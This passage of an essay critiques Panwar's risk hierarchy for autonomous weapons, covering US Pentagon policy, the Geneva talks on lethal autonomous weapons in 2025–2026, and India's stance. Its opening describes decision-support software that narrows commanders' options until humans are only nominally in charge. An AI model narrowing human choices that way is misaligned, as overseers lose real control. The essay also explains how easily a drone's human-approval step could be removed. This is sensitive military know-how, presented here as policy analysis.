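XAI may be least helpful in planning, where commanders most need it. An analyst can check a reported tank by looking again, but nobody can check a plan for next week's offensive that way. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that the more creative an AI system's strategy is, the harder it is for people to understand, so commanders could carry out plans they do not understand. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* describes a slower process in which software narrows the options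 a commander considers, until the human is only "nominally in charge". An explanation of the recommended option would not reveal the options the software left out.

Panwar deserves credit for covering decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not extend to these systems, although they already generate target recommendations. But Panwar ranks every decision-support system as less risky than every weapon because it does not fire anything itself. Software that recommends houses to bomb therefore ranks below an Iron Dome battery that intercepts rockets, which is hard to reconcile with his principle of ranking systems by the harm they could cause.

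### Weapons that fit two levels

Panwar applied the model to more than 25 existing weapons and seven hypothetical or generic ones, using public information and some assumptions. He calls this validation. It shows that he can assign weapons to his classes, but not that weapons at higher levels cause more harm or that another officer would assign them the same way.

Some of his own examples are hard to classify. He names the SGR-A1, a South Korean robot sentry, as a purely defensive weapon. If an army let it fire without approval, it would be at the medium level as a defensive weapon but at the unacceptable level as a weapon that seeks out people. The chapter has no rule for deciding which level applies. He is lenient towards defensive weapons mainly because armies usually use them over their own territory, where they are unlikely to harm civilians. This is a good reason for Iron Dome, but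 a border sentry may well encounter refugees or farmers. The obvious fix is to classify a weapon that seeks out people by that feature, even if it is also defensive.

Swarms have a similar problem. Panwar places them at the high level because engineers do not fully understand the behaviour that emerges when many drones interact, though he thinks tests can keep it within bounds. Yet in his table of examples, he lists an Israeli system used against Hamas at the medium level, among the sensors and shooters of networked weapons, while describing it as a fully autonomous swarm. This may be a slip, but he intended his classes not to overlap.

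Panwar cites a UN report that the Kargu-2 drone autonomously hunted down members of Khalifa Haftar's forces in Libya in 2020. He says the drone would move to Level 1, the unacceptable level, if it could recognise faces. Some reports claimed it could, but others later refuted them. However, his definition of human-targeting weapons includes those that seek out "combatants as a class", which does not require face recognition. If the drone was hunting soldiers and not their vehicles, it already belonged at Level 1, and a type of weapon he hoped nobody would develop had already been used in combat.

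### Military ethos and the Pentagon's directive

Panwar designed the hierarchy for armies that intend to obey the law, so it mostly measures the risk that a weapon will malfunction, not the risk that someone will misuse it. He believes soldiers' values protect civilians more than the fear of breaking the law does. He also argues that self-interest leads commanders to avoid unpredictable weapons, which may miss the enemy or kill their own troops. He leaves terrorists to a separate analysis, but notes that a swarm an army could justify using in war might be very dangerous if terrorists obtained it.

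His chief example of self-regulation is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The directive requires realistic testing of all autonomous weapons. Most also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*). Shanahan says that senior leaders review a weapon before development and again before fielding. Certain defensive weapons are exempt from this approval, but only if an operator supervises them and they target equipment. A robot sentry that fires at people would not be exempt, so the directive is clearer on this point than Panwar's model.

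The directive is also easy to change. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it by early September 2026. One purpose of the order, quoted in a statement from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Some barriers may be unnecessary, and faster approval does not have to mean worse testing. Panwar expected self-interest to keep armies careful, but an army that fears falling behind a rival also has an interest in speed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has drafted its own rules, partly out of unease about the administration's changes.

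A policy change can also alter a weapon's risk level without any change to the weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons can run fully autonomously and are kept semi-autonomous only by policy. New orders could quickly move such a weapon from Panwar's medium risk level to his high one.

### A rival model

Blanchard and colleagues rate a particular use of a weapon, whereas Panwar rates the type of weapon. They use a framework from climate science to assess the hazard (for instance, the weapon's autonomy or payload), who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what safeguards exist. They then place the possible harm on a grid with five grades of severity and five bands of likelihood to get a rating of negligible, low, high or extreme. If the evidence for a likelihood is weak, they raise the rating.

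They also ask how much risk a community is willing to accept, and suggest a formula from legal theory for weighing a principle *x*, such as distinction, against a competing interest *y*, such as national security:

W(x,y) = (W(x) × I(x)) / (W(y) × C(y))

W(x) and W(y) are the abstract importance of the principle and the security interest, I(x) is how badly the weapon would interfere with the principle, and C(y) is how much the security interest matters in the case at hand. A high result favours protecting the principle. They give no values for these terms because people would see the numbers as arbitrary, so for now the formula mainly shows what a decision-maker has to compare. The grid they offer as a first sketch rates major harm as a low risk if its likelihood is under 20 percent. A one-in-six chance of destroying a hospital would therefore count as low risk, which few people would accept.

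Even so, this approach considers the presence of civilians, which Panwar's five parameters omit even though it largely decided his verdicts on the three missions of 2018. His hierarchy gives a drone built to destroy tanks the same risk level over an empty desert as over a town, while Blanchard and colleagues would rate the two missions differently. An army could use Panwar's levels to decide how strictly to test the drone, and a better version of Blanchard and colleagues' grid to decide where to send it. But it would need estimates of how often the drone makes mistakes in each place, which are hard to get in wartime.

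## A ban, regulation, the UN talks and India

In his 2018 monograph, Panwar argued that a general ban on autonomous weapons would not work. Three of his reasons were already familiar. Autonomy develops gradually, as Anderson and Waxman had written, so there is no natural place to draw the line in a treaty. The technology is also dual-use, since a car and a weapon can use much the same software to recognise a lorry, and nobody is going to ban cars that use it. Finally, he did not expect the major military powers to sign.

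Panwar's best argument concerns verification. A drone that needs an operator's permission to attack still flies to the area, finds a tank, follows it and works out how to hit it before showing the operator a picture and waiting. By then it has done everything that is hard to engineer. To make the drone fully autonomous, a programmer only has to remove the wait, and could do so the day after an inspector read the code. Panwar concluded that this last change is trivial and that outsiders would find it almost impossible to verify that nobody had made it.

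This is a serious problem for any treaty that bans full autonomy but permits weapons with a human in the loop. Every army that obeyed the treaty would still have nearly everything it needed to break the treaty, and its rivals would know that. A country that wants a nuclear bomb has to enrich uranium or produce plutonium in large plants, which takes time and gives inspectors something to watch. An army could make the drone fully autonomous in the first week of a war, without any such plant.

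States have nevertheless banned weapons without providing for inspections. In 1995 they agreed a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the same treaty under which they now discuss LAWS. The United States, Russia, China and India all joined, even though lasers are dual-use and armies also need them to measure range and guide bombs. But few commanders wanted blinding lasers, whereas many want swarms.

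Landmines are a closer comparison because armies did value them. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has more than 160 members, though the same four powers stayed out. In 2025 five members that border Russia gave notice that they would leave. Campaigners can fairly say that the ban lasted for decades without the major powers and changed what most armies do, though Panwar could reply that it began to fail where governments most feared an attack.

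### Whether the objection reaches his own bans

The three bans that Panwar proposed in 2024 are just as hard to verify. An outsider can't see whether a nuclear torpedo would wait for an order, or whether a drone's network is still learning. A ban on weapons that seek out people is a little easier to verify, since a drone whose warhead is too small to damage a tank probably isn't meant for tanks. But a new target description could switch a larger drone from vehicles to people. Panwar concedes in his chapter that only the developer or user would know a weapon's actual level of risk.

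Panwar instead expects armies to comply out of self-interest, since they don't need inspectors to keep them from buying weapons they are afraid of. This argument works fairly well for autonomous nuclear weapons and weapons that keep learning in the field, but badly for weapons that seek out people. A drone that reliably hunted enemy infantry would be useful to the army that owned it, which would give that army a motive to cheat, and cheating would be easy.

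If self-interest can sustain a ban that nobody can verify, the lack of verification isn't a decisive objection to a broader ban either. Panwar's remaining argument is that armies expect to gain from most autonomous weapons and so would not give them up. That may well be true, but it is a claim about military value. The ease of deleting a line of code matters only where that value is high enough to tempt someone to do it.

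The regulation Panwar prefers partly avoids this difficulty. An army can inspect its own software, record who approved each strike and punish an officer who changes the settings. These measures wouldn't reassure a rival, but national rules don't need to do that. A treaty limiting time and area would face the same difficulty as a ban, because those limits would also be set in software.

### From scenarios to classes of weapon

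Panwar's alternative in 2018 was to tie rules to scenarios. States would accept autonomy in the desert, for instance, and reject it against terrorists who live among civilians. He doubted that such rules would change what armies did. The idea has an advantage over his later one because it takes account of who is near the target, but diplomats could keep finding new cases to argue over.

By 2024 Panwar was more hopeful. He wrote that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had stalled because its discussions were very general and usually treated all AI-enabled weapons as one category, so states could not identify exactly where they disagreed. He proposed that states first agree on the approach of his Risk Hierarchy and then assign each class of system to a level. They might agree to leave the least risky systems free of international rules and to consider bans on the few most dangerous.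 For the levels in between, they would develop and share good practice.

Panwar would start at the bottom of the hierarchy and work upwards. An early agreement may make the next one easier for diplomats, but the bottom consists of logistics and maintenance software, which nobody was proposing to ban. States could spend years agreeing not to ban it while armies bought the weapons at the top. Panwar's reasons for the three bans suggest starting at the top, where he thinks the possible harm is worst and, at least for nuclear weapons, already sees wide consensus.

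The other half of the proposal was self-regulation. Panwar thought that national rules such as the Pentagon's directive would help states reach an international consensus. Austria argued nearly the opposite at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Its delegate wanted to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Armies might sincerely follow their own rules and still disagree about which strikes are lawful.

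### The talks in Geneva

States held informal meetings of experts on LAWS in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up the GGE, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Amandeep Gill, then India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, chaired the group in 2017 and 2018. By the end of 2019 states had accepted 11 non-binding guiding principles, most of which the group had first adopted under Gill. They affirm that IHL applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for them. Panwar likes the principle against treating weapons as if they were people.

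In 2023 states gave the group the new task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The diplomats were to write the contents of an agreement before anyone had decided whether it would be a treaty. They met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, and worked through successive versions of a single draft.

The drafts bear on Panwar's argument about what it means to select a target. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. Under this draft, a weapon still counts even if a human has set the parameters of the target or an army uses it only to destroy objects, so a Harpy would qualify.

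On the group's last evening in September 2026, the chair, In den Bosch, explained the revised wording on the record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation that planners have identified, from a class of targets within which the weapon selects what to hit. A weapon sent against a class still counts as a LAWS. Panwar's "group select" covers both. On the chair's reading, officers who locate an enemy tank battalion and send a swarm after it have chosen a specific group, but if they send the swarm to destroy whatever tanks it finds in 100 square kilometres, they have chosen a class and the weapon does the selecting.

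Panwar would also call that swarm fully autonomous, so he could accept the label, and a system can be on the list without being forbidden. But he argued that a human who describes a group has selected the targets in it, and the chair's reading does not support that claim in the scenario where his case is most persuasive.

In den Bosch also said that the wording depends on what a weapon is capable of, whatever its purpose or main function. This seems to address the problem of the drone that needs its operator's approval to attack. If the operator can turn off the approval step, the drone is capable of attacking without approval, so it meets the definition even if its owner promises to leave the step on. But this makes the category very wide. If Panwar is right that removing the approval step is trivial, a great many weapons that armies regard as human-controlled are only a small change away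 from qualifying. States could instead define autonomous weapons by their current settings, but nobody can check those. Because a definition based on capability covers weapons that few governments want to prohibit, it makes more sense for rules about use than for a ban on possession.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch called the result "monumental". Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut, but it still thought the agreed elements were a solid basis for negotiation. Besides the definition, the report covers human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and accountability. It recommends that the Review Conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

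Turkey's statement that evening suggests how little the agreement committed states to. Its delegate was ready to accept the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. The delegate added that it did not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised beforehand, and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. The position of Turkey, which builds the Kargu-2, is thus very close to Panwar's own account of human control.

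### The Review Conference of November 2026

The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Halfway through, 98 of them backed a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who supports a treaty and writes a newsletter for Lex International, a Geneva group. He reports that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen states wanted it within a year.

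The CCW works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. By Thursday evening delegations had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", which puzzled people because the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. At about two on Saturday morning the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by half past three. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open what it would contain and whether it would be binding.

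Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, describes this as a failure to agree on a mandate for a binding ban. The AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), describes it more favourably, as countries opening a path towards an agreement. Both descriptions are fair, because a binding protocol could still come out of the process, but Russia or the United States could stop it at any point.

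Panwar's expectation that the major powers would refuse has been largely right so far. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, that LAWS had big advantages, and that states should decide for themselves how to control them. Løvold describes the United States as working alongside Russia to weaken the text. China's position is less clear. It told the preparatory meeting that it supported continuing to develop rules for new technologies within the CCW, and it asked for a mandate everyone could accept, which commits it to very little.

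His 2024 diagnosis has held up less well. The diplomats spent three years on detailed drafting and reached agreement on substance, which is some evidence that detail helps. However, they organised the work by topic, and nobody has tried his class-by-class method. In November the talks broke down over whether to negotiate binding rules at all. It is not clear that a better list of weapon classes would have changed the position of the Russian delegation, which, according to talk in the corridors, had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Panwar's 2018 explanation, that powerful states do not want to be bound, fits these events better than his 2024 one.

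The conference also did not test his argument about verification, because in Løvold's account the dispute never got as far as inspections. The working definition is provisional, but it counts somewhat against the claim that gradual progress leaves nowhere to draw a line, since states did draw one. Some of them accepted it only because being on the wrong side of it has no consequences yet.

Løvold thinks the states that want a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere, as the opponents of landmines did in the 1990s. They could then write stronger rules without Russia's consent. Panwar's objection would fully apply to such a treaty, because the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons on a large scale would be outside it.

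### India

In 2018 Panwar judged India's position on LAWS non-committal, even though an Indian diplomat was chairing the talks. He also warned that India was leaving itself vulnerable by neglecting the weapons themselves. The two complaints are connected, because a government that has not decided which autonomous weapons it needs will struggle to say which rules it could accept.

In December 2023 India was one of only four states to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on LAWS, but in November 2025 it voted for that year's resolution in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament. In explaining its vote, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. It abstained on one paragraph because it does not think human rights law belongs in the First Committee. It also repeated that the CCW is the right forum, one that can balance "military necessity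 and humanitarian imperatives".

So India's vote showed more goodwill towards the process but did not mean that it now supported a ban. In the same document, India explains why it abstained on the landmine resolution. It supports the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines but points to the defence needs of states with long borders, and says that effective alternative technologies would make elimination much easier. It doesn't name any, but an armed robot sentry is one obvious candidate, and a treaty against weapons that target people would probably forbid it.

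On 24 February 2026, India (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament that human judgement and oversight are essential when armed forces use AI. It said that existing law fully covers LAWS and that the GGE's guiding principles already make this clear. It also described a domestic framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence, with principles including reliability, safety and transparency, and warned against stigmatising new technologies. It stated that humans would take the decision to use nuclear weapons.

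That last commitment matches one of Panwar's three bans, at least as a national policy. The statement didn't cover the other two bans or whether India wants a treaty. His 2018 description therefore still fits India's position on binding rules, although India now says much more about how it intends to use AI. Civilsdaily, an Indian exam-preparation site, reported before the Review Conference that Lex International had named India with the United States and Russia among the opponents. Civilsdaily is a weak source for a diplomatic record, and its report is better evidence of how campaigners see India than of what India's delegates did.

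Panwar had a chance to present the Risk Hierarchy to officials at the Delhi seminar that the defence and foreign ministries held in January 2025, but there is no sign that the ministries adopted it. India's statement of February 2026 doesn't mention him, and it organises its framework around principles such as transparency, while he sorts weapons into levels of risk. The statement's similarities to his work, such as the stress on human responsibility and the dislike of alarming language, are common among governments that want to keep their options open.

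An Indian commander with a swarm would need to know whether their judgment before launch is enough, as Panwar argues, or whether an officer must also approve each strike. Neither India's phrase "human judgement and oversight" nor Lieutenant General Shinghal's insistence on human judgment at the Delhi summit in February 2026 makes this clear.

The result in Geneva probably suits India for now, because it keeps the subject in the forum India prefers, where the consensus rule gives every state, including India, a veto. If the states that want a treaty negotiate one outside the CCW, India will have to choose between accepting rules it did not shape and staying out, as it has with the treaty banning landmines.
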